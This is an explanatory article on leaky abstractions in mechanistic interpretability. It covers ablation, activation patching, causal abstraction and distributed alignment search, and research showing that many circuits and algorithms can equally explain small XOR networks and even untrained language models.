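# Leaky Abstractions in Mechanistic Interpretability

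## What an abstraction claims about a network, and how it can leak

Mechanistic interpretability explains the behaviour of neural networks by studying the computation inside them. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, so even the engineers who trained a model cannot say how it arrives at an answer. The field grew out of several older lines of work on language and vision. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and about ten other institutions listed its unsolved questions in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

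Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they can read every number in it and repeat every multiplication. Nobody can follow an explanation at that level, so researchers replace it with a simpler description, called an abstraction. It may be a circuit (a subset of the network's parts and connections that supposedly produces some behaviour), a feature (a property of the input or of the computation that the network supposedly represents), an algorithm, or just the name of a task. An abstraction leaks when something it leaves out changes the answer to the question researchers wanted it to settle.

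Every abstraction leaves something out. *Research agenda*, a forum essay on how to formalise abstraction, separates information about what a program does from information about how it does it. The instruction "sort this list" specifies the output exactly but not the sorting method. An abstraction can't keep the exact implementation and leave out the behaviour, because anyone with the implementation can work out the behaviour. Most useful abstractions leave out some of both, so they can be wrong about the method and about the output for some inputs.

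### The transformer

Most networks studied in this field are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. The model has a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each position separately, passing its numbers through a bank of neurons. Both kinds read from the residual stream and add their results back to it, so a later component can use anything an earlier one added. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit makes that token more likely.

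A model's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations, the numbers it computes on a particular input, change with each input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test subject, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. Even if each head and each block is treated as a single component, there are 2^156 possible subsets of components, and any of them could in principle be proposed as a circuit.

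### Three choices behind an explanation

Researchers have studied how very small networks add for several years. Barez and colleagues list studies of ordinary integer addition and of modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Before answering "How does the model add?", a researcher must make three choices, each of which can split what sounds like one question into several.

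One choice is how to divide the network. A researcher can treat each head and MLP block as a unit, or each neuron, or each direction in the residual stream, meaning a particular pattern across many activations. If the units are heads, the question about addition becomes "which heads carry the two numbers to the position where the answer appears?" If they are directions, it becomes "which direction represents the last digit of the sum?" One head can write to many directions, and one direction can receive contributions from many heads, so a complete answer about heads does not translate part by part into an answer about directions. Researchers who train auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to find useful directions must also choose the settings for those networks.

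Researchers also choose which inputs count as one behaviour. "Adding" might cover 3 + 4, 36 + 59, "thirty-six plus fifty-nine", and a restaurant bill to total. If a researcher tests only sums without a carry, such as 32 + 45, the results will not show how the model carries a ten, and a circuit that passes every test may fail on 36 + 59. The circuit would still correctly describe how the model adds without carrying, but that answers a narrower question than the one the researcher began with.

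The remaining choice is what algorithm the parts carry out. A network that adds three numbers a, b and c might compute a + b first and then add c, compute b + c first and then add a, or look the answer up in a memorised table. These algorithms differ only in what the network computes along the way. They give the same output on every input, so we can't tell them apart from their outputs alone.

Even with two options for each of the three choices, the question has eight versions. Researchers can find a clean answer to one version without learning much about the other seven.

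Short labels for single parts hide the same choices. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the participants argued over a "French neuron", which fires on French text. One of them objected that the label describes only when the neuron fires, not what it does. The neuron might do something inexplicable that happens to come up only in French. Models contain several such neurons, which presumably do different jobs, so much of what each one contributes to the model could be behavior the label doesn't predict. The participant who had raised the example agreed and said it was meant only as evidence that the model has more structure than a random network.

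The same participants disagreed about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and the model has now reached another "A", the head raises the score of "B". One participant guessed that "they do induction" might be less than 1 percent of an explanation of these heads. Another asked how much of the performance lost by removing the heads would return if a researcher replaced them with a few lines of code that did only strict induction. The estimate then rose to between 10 and 20 percent, and a participant said that earlier experiments gave about the same figure. These are recollections in a conversation, and the answer probably varies with the size of the model. Still, the estimate rose by a factor of ten or more once the participants had agreed on what "explained" meant.

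### Where the term comes from

The programmer and writer Joel Spolsky introduced the term "leaky abstraction" to software in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002). His opening example is TCP, the internet protocol that delivers messages reliably even though it runs on top of IP, a protocol that may lose or garble them. A programmer who uses TCP can usually ignore IP, but has to think about it again when somebody cuts the cable or an unreliable network makes everything very slow.

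Another example from *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* is closer to the problem with neural networks. In the database language SQL, a programmer describes the data she wants and leaves the procedure to the database. Yet some databases respond far faster to the condition "a=b and b=c and a=c" than to "a=b and b=c", although the extra clause follows from the other two and the results are identical. Only someone who looks at how long the query takes will notice this leak. Spolsky advised programmers to learn what lies beneath the abstraction. Willison (2002), in *Leaky abstractions*, highlighted the essay's conclusion that abstractions save programmers time working but not time learning.

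People who write about AI have since borrowed the phrase. In a forum discussion about whether knowing a system's smallest parts helps anyone understand the whole, one commenter wrote that in big neural networks, every abstraction above the level of directions and simple functions of directions is extremely leaky. Another found this hard to believe, since people manage to predict animals, companies and markets with fairly simple descriptions. The two had different standards. The first wanted a description that accurately predicts all of a system's behaviour, and thought that humans and markets lack one too. The second was happy to accept less accuracy in exchange for better predictions in new situations, especially dangerous ones. Much of the disagreement about whether a given circuit or feature is "real" comes from a similar difference in standards.

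The comparison with software fails in one respect, because people wrote down what TCP and SQL should guarantee and then built implementations to meet those guarantees. *Leaky Abstractions* (2002), a blog reply to Spolsky from the same week, stressed this point, arguing that an abstraction is an idea, like a specification, and so cannot fail. On this view, either the implementation is wrong because it does not conform to the abstraction, or the programmer picked the wrong abstraction for the purpose.

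Nobody wrote a specification for how a trained network like GPT-2 should add, so when the network departs from a researcher's circuit, the error is in the researcher's description. The researcher imposed that description after training and has to withdraw or narrow it. Some philosophers of the field would dispute that such descriptions are imposed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Even if they are right, researchers still need to check that an explanation came from the network and not from their own expectations. All the common checks involve interfering with the network and observing what happens.

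### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a part's contribution. The researcher runs the model on a set of prompts and records how well it does. She then runs it again, but overwrites the output of one part, say an attention head, with something uninformative and lets the rest of the model run normally. A large drop in performance suggests the model was relying on that head.

"Something uninformative" can mean a row of zeros, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on some unrelated input. The head may never output zeros in normal use. An average preserves whatever the head contributes on every input. An output from another input looks normal by itself but can bring in information that contradicts the prompt. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* thought that any ablation pushes a model somewhat outside its usual operating conditions.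 It can disturb the step that rescales the residual stream, or remove a head whose output normally cancels part of another's. Another participant was suspicious of this defence, since a bad result may simply mean that the explanation is wrong, and a researcher cannot tell who is right from the drop in performance alone.

Activation patching is more selective. It copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. To find which parts of a model carry the second number in a sum, a researcher could take these steps.

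1. Run the model on "3 + 5 =" and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on "3 + 4 =" and record the logit of "7" minus the logit of "8". This logit difference should be well above zero.
3. Run "3 + 4 =" again, but replace the output of one head with the output saved from "3 + 5 =". Everything after that head computes from the altered stream.
4. Measure the logit difference again. If it has moved towards "8", the head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.
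5. Repeat for the other heads.

The method can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here contain a plus sign, so a head that recognises the operation has the same output in both runs, and swapping that output changes nothing. To find that head, the researcher would need a pair such as "5 + 3 =" and "5 − 3 =". The method can also miss redundant heads. If two heads both carry the second number, replacing one may have little effect, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time could dismiss both.

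### Scoring and comparing circuits

Once a researcher has settled on a circuit, she can ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is the usual name for how closely the circuit then reproduces the full model. A common formula is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, often the average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit 3.3. The circuit scores (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model on this measure, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

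The score depends heavily on how badly the ablated model performs. A comment under *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* illustrates this with a similar score based on prediction loss, where lower is better. If the intact model has a loss of 2, a fully ablated one a loss of 13, and the substitute a loss of 3, then the substitute recovers 10 of the 11 points, about 91 percent. Despite this high score, an increase in loss from 2 to 3 is a severe decline, equivalent to losing much of the computing power that went into training.

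The LessWrong dialogue pushed this objection further. One participant argued that GPT-2 small, measured against an ablated baseline, is already most of the way to GPT-4, so an explanation could score very well and still miss everything that makes GPT-4 stronger. The other side's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of words the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. Researchers could account for 77 percent of the head's effect on ordinary text by restricting it to this kind of behaviour, and for 30 to 40 percent with a more specific explanation. Critics wanted closer to 99 percent for large models. The defenders doubted that anyone would ever reach that figure, or that an explanation needs to be so complete to be useful. Their position seems fair if the goal is to understand roughly how a mechanism works, but much less so if it is to rule out a rare and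 dangerous behaviour.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a circuit's failures. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, while a circuit has 8 on one and 0 on the other. The averages match, so the circuit's faithfulness is exactly 1, even though it does not favor the right answer over the wrong one on the second prompt.

Researchers often want to compare two circuits, such as one for addition and one for subtraction. One measure is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If each circuit has 10 heads and they share 6, there are 14 different heads in all, and the overlap is 6/14, or about 0.43. The overlap ranges from 0 for circuits with nothing in common to 1 for identical circuits. The result depends on whether the items counted are heads or connections, since two circuits may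 use the same heads but connect them differently. The overlap also measures only which parts are present, so a head that appears in both circuits may do different things in each.

### Causal abstraction

Ablation and patching can establish that a part of a network matters. A claim about an algorithm also says what each part does, for example that certain activations hold the sum of the first two numbers. Geiger and colleagues test such claims with the theory of causal abstraction, which they present as a guard against "just-so" stories about models. The theory's central requirement for a faithful simplification is that two procedures give the same result. A researcher can intervene on the network and then translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate first and then make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

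For example, a researcher might hypothesize that a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, first computes an intermediate sum S = a + b and then adds c. The hypothesis comes with an alignment map, a function that matches activations to variables. Here it might match S to a particular group of neurons in a middle layer. The researcher picks a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). Without intervention, the network should output 6 on the base input.

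She runs the network on the source and saves the activations that supposedly hold S. Then she runs it on the base, replacing the same activations with the saved ones, and reads the output. This is an interchange intervention. The same swap in the algorithm sets S to its source value, 4 + 5 = 9, and leaves c at its base value, 3, so the output must be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also gives 12, it passes this test. If it gives 9, the activations probably held only a, because 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it still gives 6, they held nothing that the network used.

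In symbols, let L be the network, H the algorithm, and i an intervention on the network. Let τ be the map that translates a full state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. The requirement is that

τ(Solve(L with i)) = Solve(H with ω(i))

for every intervention under consideration, where "Solve" means running the model and writing down the value of every variable. Geiger and colleagues show that the move from network to algorithm breaks down into three operations. It drops some variables altogether, it merges groups of variables into one (many neurons become S), and it merges values (many different patterns of activation all count as "S is 9"). Each operation throws away detail, and the equation is a check that the lost detail makes no difference to the interventions under test.

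In real networks, the intermediate sum is rarely stored in a separate group of neurons. It may lie along directions that run across many neurons, which also help represent other things. Geiger and colleagues therefore convert the activations to new coordinates without losing information, swap values there, and convert back. This makes the test applicable to far more networks and gives the researcher much more freedom in deciding where S is.

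A network seldom passes every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the network's output matches the prediction for 46 of 50 pairs of base and source inputs, the IIA is 0.92.

A poorly chosen pair of inputs can make a wrong hypothesis look right. Suppose the network computes b + c first, and the activations in the example hold this sum instead of S. On the source, the sum is 5 + 6 = 11. Swapping it into the base gives 1 + 11 = 12, which is also what the wrong hypothesis predicts. The results match because each number in the source is three more than its counterpart in the base, so it doesn't matter which two the swap brings across. The source (4, 6, 9) would distinguish the two hypotheses, because swapping in a + b gives 10 + 3 = 13, while swapping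 in b + c gives 1 + 15 = 16.

An IIA of 0.92 can also result from different patterns of failure. The four failures might be scattered at random, or they might be the only four pairs whose total exceeded 20. In the second case the network may well handle large sums in another way, and the researcher will find out only if she sorts the failures by input.

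## Every valid explanation of a network that computes exclusive-or

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one explanation passes once a researcher has settled on the units, the inputs and a test. They borrowed a term from statistics and called an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the field's own criteria for a fixed behaviour. Nobody can list every candidate explanation of a language model, so they trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. They knew of no earlier circuit paper that openly assumed a unique explanation, but many papers write about "the circuit" for a task.

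### The task and the network

Exclusive-or (XOR) is a logic gate, a basic operation on zeros and ones. It takes two inputs, A and B, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. AND returns 1 if both inputs are 1, OR returns 1 if at least one is, and NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. NAND returns the opposite of AND, and NOR returns the opposite of OR.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates. Méloux and colleagues tested two of them on their main example network. One is (A OR B) AND (A NAND B), which means "at least one, and not both". The other is (B AND NOT A) OR (A AND NOT B), which means "only B, or only A".

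| A | B | A OR B | A NAND B | At least one, and not both | Only B | Only A | Only B, or only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final results match on every row, but the intermediate values don't. OR and NAND each give the same output for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while "only B" and "only A" each give different outputs for those two inputs.

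The example network is a plain MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of three neurons each, and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible sets of connections, far fewer than in GPT-2 small.

### Finding a circuit and then interpreting it

Méloux and colleagues describe two strategies for explaining a network. One of them, "where-then-what", goes from circuit to algorithm.

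1. List the possible sub-networks and run each one by itself on the inputs.
2. Keep those whose output always matches the full network's.
3. For each circuit that remains, try to assign a logic gate to every neuron, with a cut-off that decides which activations count as 1 and which as 0.
4. Keep an assignment only if it is consistent, meaning that each neuron's value, once translated into 0 or 1, is what its gate would return for the translated values it receives.

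The example network had 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

In their appendix, Méloux and colleagues list every reading of one circuit from another XOR network, which makes it easier to see where such numbers come from. The circuit, which has four hidden neurons and an output, has 24 readings. A certain neuron in the first hidden layer is a NAND gate in twelve of them and a NOR gate in the other twelve, depending only on where the cut-off is set.

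| A | B | Neuron's activation | Cut-off at −0.003 (NAND) | Cut-off at 0.321 (NOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | between the two | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | between the two | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron has high, middling and low activations, but a logic gate has only two values, so a researcher has to group the middling activations with either the high or the low ones. Nothing in the activations favours either choice, and each choice gives the neuron a different gate label. The circuit's other first-layer neuron is just as ambiguous, and the researcher gives it the remaining label.

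The number of possible readings also grows because some combinations of values never occur. Suppose the two first-layer neurons compute NAND and NOR. NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and then NOR is 0 as well, so the next layer never receives a 0 from NAND together with a 1 from NOR. A second-layer neuron that turns on only when both are 0 can be read as NOR of the two neurons or as NOT of the NAND neuron alone, because these gates differ only on the missing combination. The appendix lists both readings.

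That network had 59 circuits and 114,230 readings in total. Many of the readings probably differ only in choices like these, and few researchers would call two names for one neuron's behaviour rival theories. A researcher could also distinguish some of the readings by forcing the missing combination on the network and watching how the second-layer neuron responds.

### Proposing an algorithm and then locating it

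The opposite strategy, "what-then-where", starts with a formula and looks for the activations that hold its intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues scored each match by its IIA, the share of activation swaps that produce the output the formula predicts. XOR has four inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source, and a program can test every swap. For just the two formulas in the first table, the example network had 159 minimal alignment maps with a perfect IIA of 1, including more than one for each formula.

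These two formulas describe different computations inside the network, as a swap worked out by hand shows. Take (0, 1) as the base, for which the network outputs 1, and (1, 0) as the source. If a group of neurons holds "A OR B", copying its activations from the source leaves the output at 1, since A OR B is 1 for both inputs. If the group holds "only B", the copied value is 0 and "only A" keeps its base value of 0, so the output drops to 0. One group of neurons cannot give both results, so a network that passes every test for both formulas must hold their variables in different groups, although the groups may overlap.

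The network from the appendix gave a less dramatic result. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, and only four fitted perfectly, with 12 alignment maps in total. All four formulas rely on the same two facts, whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. One is (A OR B) AND (A NAND B). Another is NOT ((A AND B) OR (A NOR B)), which is the same formula with the intermediate values negated. All 12 maps also place A AND B, or its negation, in the same neuron. The readings of the single circuit had allowed the two labels to go on either first-layer neuron, so the swaps seem to have settled which neuron has which label.

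The averages over many networks with three neurons per hidden layer show the same contrast. Each network had an average of 52.3 circuits, and each circuit had 2,270 readings. By comparison, about 2.7 formulas fitted each network, with 9.86 alignment maps in total, so the example with 159 maps seems unusual. Swapping activations is a much stricter test than reading gates off a circuit, but more than one formula usually still passed it.

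### How the counts change with size and training

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a later study of small networks trained on similar logic tasks, also found significantly more equivalent circuits in wider networks.

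Training one network on more gates at once, up to four, lowered the counts instead. Presumably the tasks have to share the same few neurons, which leaves less room for alternatives. Even so, Méloux and colleagues report that the problem persists with more tasks, a larger network, longer training or noisy inputs.

When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the training inputs, the average number of circuits fell from 52.3 to 28.6, but the average number of readings per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400. Training the network until its error was extremely small modestly reduced the number of formulas that fitted. Some untrained networks compute a logic gate by chance, and they too had several explanations.

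Méloux and colleagues also searched the last layers of a network that classifies digits and found 3,209 valid circuits. So having many valid circuits isn't limited to networks that compute logic gates. The digit result is weaker evidence about algorithms, though, because it is a count of circuits, not of the computations they carry out.

### Which explanations conflict

Having several explanations is often harmless. "The network computes XOR" and "this neuron turns on unless both inputs are 1" can both be true, because the first describes the whole behaviour and the second describes one step in producing it. Philosophers of science who accept this call it explanatory pluralism. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases through their definition of incompatibility. They call two explanations incompatible if both cover the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but describe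 different computations.

By this definition, two readings are incompatible even if they differ only in the name of one gate. The count also depends on the test a reading has to pass, and the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, as Sun and Toneva (2026) observe in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. The total of 45,543 is therefore a poor measure of how many different theories of the network survive.

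The two formulas that fitted the example network are better evidence of a real conflict, since they propose different intermediate values. Someone could still reply that the network computes both sets of values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, calls this redundancy overdetermination, meaning that several separate mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour. Each explanation would then be right about some of the neurons and wrong only if presented as complete. The follow-up recommends that researchers who find several equally good explanations report all of them rather than an arbitrary one.

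Realists about mechanisms hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, regardless of what anyone can prove about it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not dispute this. To identify that algorithm, a realist still needs evidence that rules out the other candidates.

### Whether a unique explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues allow that people may not need a unique explanation to predict what a network will do or to change it. They think having several equally good explanations becomes a problem if people expect interpretability to give them understanding.

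The pragmatic reply seems right for any prediction that researchers have checked. Each XOR formula predicts the network's output correctly on every possible input. Someone who wants to edit the network needs more than correct output predictions, because "A OR B" and "only B" imply different results for the swap worked out above. Larger models also have inputs that nobody has tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data.

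Disagreement also matters when an explanation has to serve as evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems reach their decisions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same tool would document the same explanation. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for circuits behind a single language task, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, and turned each circuit into a standard statement of where the behaviour arises and how many parts it involves. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, and 73.2 percent of pairs of these statements disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. When size was removed from the statements and circuits were compared only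 with others of the same size, 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed.

Mahale tested only one model and one task. At a fixed size, the circuits gave more stable statements than random circuits did, so the search captures something about the model. But an auditor cannot use an explanation that changes with the software's settings, even if it helps the engineer who found it.

Choosing the simplest theory is the usual way to decide between theories that fit equally well, but it does not always leave a single explanation of a circuit. For circuits, the simplest explanation is normally the one with the fewest parts. In the appendix network, the formula (A OR B) AND (A NAND B) has two alignment maps, which put A OR B in different first-layer neurons. Each map uses two neurons, so neither is smaller. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which the two smallest explanations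 are mirror images of each other, so no rule that treats both sides alike could pick one. Training a network to be sparse does not reliably make its explanation unique either. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found only a weak correlation between uniqueness and methods such as L1 regularisation, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that more varied interventions are a better remedy for redundant mechanisms than requiring less of an explanation. Dropping a test cannot reduce the number of valid explanations, because every explanation that passed before still passes.

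### Whether the result holds in larger models

A network with six hidden neurons may be a poor guide to a language model. The toy results suggest that a language model's much greater width should increase the number of alternative explanations, but that having to perform a huge number of tasks with the same components should reduce it.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, applied exhaustive testing to three language models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with values from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in the example) for 28 of the 32 combinations of model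 and question. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had that effect.

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model favored the right answer only slightly, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these two sets of cases after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

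These experiments show that real language models can have interchangeable groups of neurons. However, the experiments covered only 12 preselected neurons at a time, and they established which neurons can change an answer, not which algorithm the model runs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites similar evidence from a larger model, Llama-2 7B, where parallel pathways write the same answer.

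Large models should also have many circuits for one task on theoretical grounds. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several faithful circuits with little overlap can exist. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets must add up to nearly the same result, and a small discrepancy doesn't matter if one answer scores well above the others. The proof is about which connections belong to a circuit, and two circuits that share few connections may still carry out the same algorithm.

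## Fitting an algorithm to untrained networks

The alignment maps in the XOR experiments could only match variables to whole neurons, so a program could try every map. A layer has infinitely many directions, so when variables can match any direction, researchers train the map instead, using the tested algorithm's outputs as targets. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how much a trained map can achieve by itself. With a flexible enough map, they matched an algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random.

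### Distributed alignment search

The usual way to train a map is distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a rotation of a layer's activations. A rotation helps, for example, when a network computes S = a + b on the way to (a + b) × c, but stores S + c in one neuron and S − c in another. On the base input (1, 1, 2), S and c are both 2, so the neurons hold 4 and 0. On the source input (3, 3, 4), S is 6 and c is 4, so they hold 10 and 2.

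Swapping the source's S into the base should give 6 × 2 = 12. Copying the first neuron makes the two neuron values 10 and 0, which the later layers treat as S = 5 and c = 5, so the output is 25. Copying the second neuron outputs 3, and copying both outputs the source's answer, 24, so no choice of neurons gives 12. But half the sum of the two neurons is S, and half their difference is c. A 45-degree rotation therefore produces one coordinate for S and another for c, and swapping the S coordinate gives 12.

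In a real layer nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS searches for one as follows.

1. Choose a layer, a variable of the algorithm and the number of coordinates that should hold it. Start from an arbitrary rotation.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate the layer's activations from both runs.
3. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, undo the rotation and let the later layers compute an output.
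4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network gives the algorithm's output a higher probability, and leave the network's own weights alone.
5. Repeat with many pairs, then measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

In symbols, the new activation is

h′ = φ⁻¹(P φ(h_source) + (1 − P) φ(h_base))

Here φ is the map, which in DAS is a rotation, and P keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero.

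Step 4 trains the map to fit the hypothesis, so a high IIA may mean that the map has found a variable the network uses, or that the map does some of the computation itself. A rotation only turns the axes, so it can't compute much.

### Why researchers use linear maps

A rotation is linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps, but researchers use them because they believe that networks store information along directions, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this hypothesis with work from the 1980s, which found that training spreads information over overlapping groups of neurons. It also cites later studies that used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual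 recall and game playing. Neuroscientists also argue for linear maps on the grounds that if a weighted sum can recover some information, later parts of the system can probably read it easily too.

Some small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store information non-linearly. They learned to repeat lists of symbols by encoding each symbol's identity as a vector's direction and its position in the list as the vector's order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues reply that networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no reason to assume in advance that they store everything linearly. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a variable that the network uses.

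### A map that does the computing

Allowing every reversible map creates a worse problem. Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, provided that five conditions hold:

- It is possible to list the inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs leave different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, for each possible output, some pattern of activations makes the later layers produce it.
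- The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with one to spare in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly when nobody intervenes.

When these conditions hold, there is a map under which every interchange intervention produces the predicted output, so the IIA is 1. The conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights keeps different inputs distinct with probability 1, if it computes with unlimited precision. The condition about outputs can fail in theory, because a language model may be unable to produce some tokens, but this seems to be rare in practice.

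The XOR formulas from the previous section illustrate such a map. Suppose the four inputs produce four different activations at some layer. The map encodes each activation as two numbers: (1, 1) for the input (0, 0), (2, 2) for (0, 1), (3, 3) for (1, 0) and (4, 4) for (1, 1). Either number alone identifies the input. The researcher declares that the first number holds the variable.

When she copies that number from the source (1, 0) to the base (0, 1), the code becomes (3, 2). No input produces this code, so she can choose any unused activation for the map to turn it back into. She picks one from which the later layers output 1 if she wants to show that the coordinate holds "A OR B", or one from which they output 0 if she wants to show that it holds "only B".

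| Source | Base | Mixed code | Output needed for "A OR B" | Output needed for "only B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 0 | 1 |

There are 12 mixed codes, and she can fill in the whole table for either formula. When maps could only select neurons, no single group of neurons could hold both variables. Now the same coordinate passes every test for both formulas, with only the map changed. The map contains the formula's answers as a lookup table, and the network only turns activations into 0 or 1.

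The proof builds a similar table layer by layer. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines the value of any variable the algorithm might need. The map then sends each mixed code to an activation that leads to the algorithm's output. There are always enough activations, because a very small change to an activation doesn't change the network's predicted output, so a continuous range of activations produces each output.

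### Experiments on trained and random networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can train it. Sutter and colleagues first tried to train one for hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The network receives two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different objects, and "no" otherwise. For example, two different shapes followed by two different faces should give "yes". In this experiment, each object was a list of four numbers, and the network was an MLP with three hidden layers of 16 neurons.

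They compared maps that only selected neurons, linear maps, and non-linear maps made from small reversible neural networks. They also tested several algorithms. One compares both pairs and then compares the results. Another computes and stores only the first pair's comparison before producing the answer.

The IIA for both of these algorithms fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. A researcher who used only linear maps could mistake the drop for a discovery about where the network keeps the comparisons. On networks with random weights, the most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80 percent in the best of five runs.

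A third algorithm, which stores the first object, stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map, although by the theorem a suitable map exists for it too. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map that reached over 99 percent on its own 1,000 training examples, but with 1.28 million examples it did not exceed 55 percent, probably because the map was too small to store such a large table. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding these maps as a sign of how contrived they are. Maps for the third algorithm were indeed hard to find, but non-linear maps for the other two were learned without much trouble.

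A separate experiment on a logic task gives clearer evidence, because Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm the network used. The task has two equivalent formulas, just as (p AND q) OR (q AND r) equals q AND (p OR r). They trained a network so that its second layer held the intermediate values of one formula, and tested it for both. Linear maps gave a perfect IIA for the built-in formula and about 0.75 for the other. When they built in the second formula instead, the first scored about 0.65. Non-linear maps removed nearly all of the difference in both cases, so only the linear maps could be used to identify the right algorithm here.

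The language-model experiment used indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which is whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models had learned the task after full training, but non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 percent on untrained models of every size.

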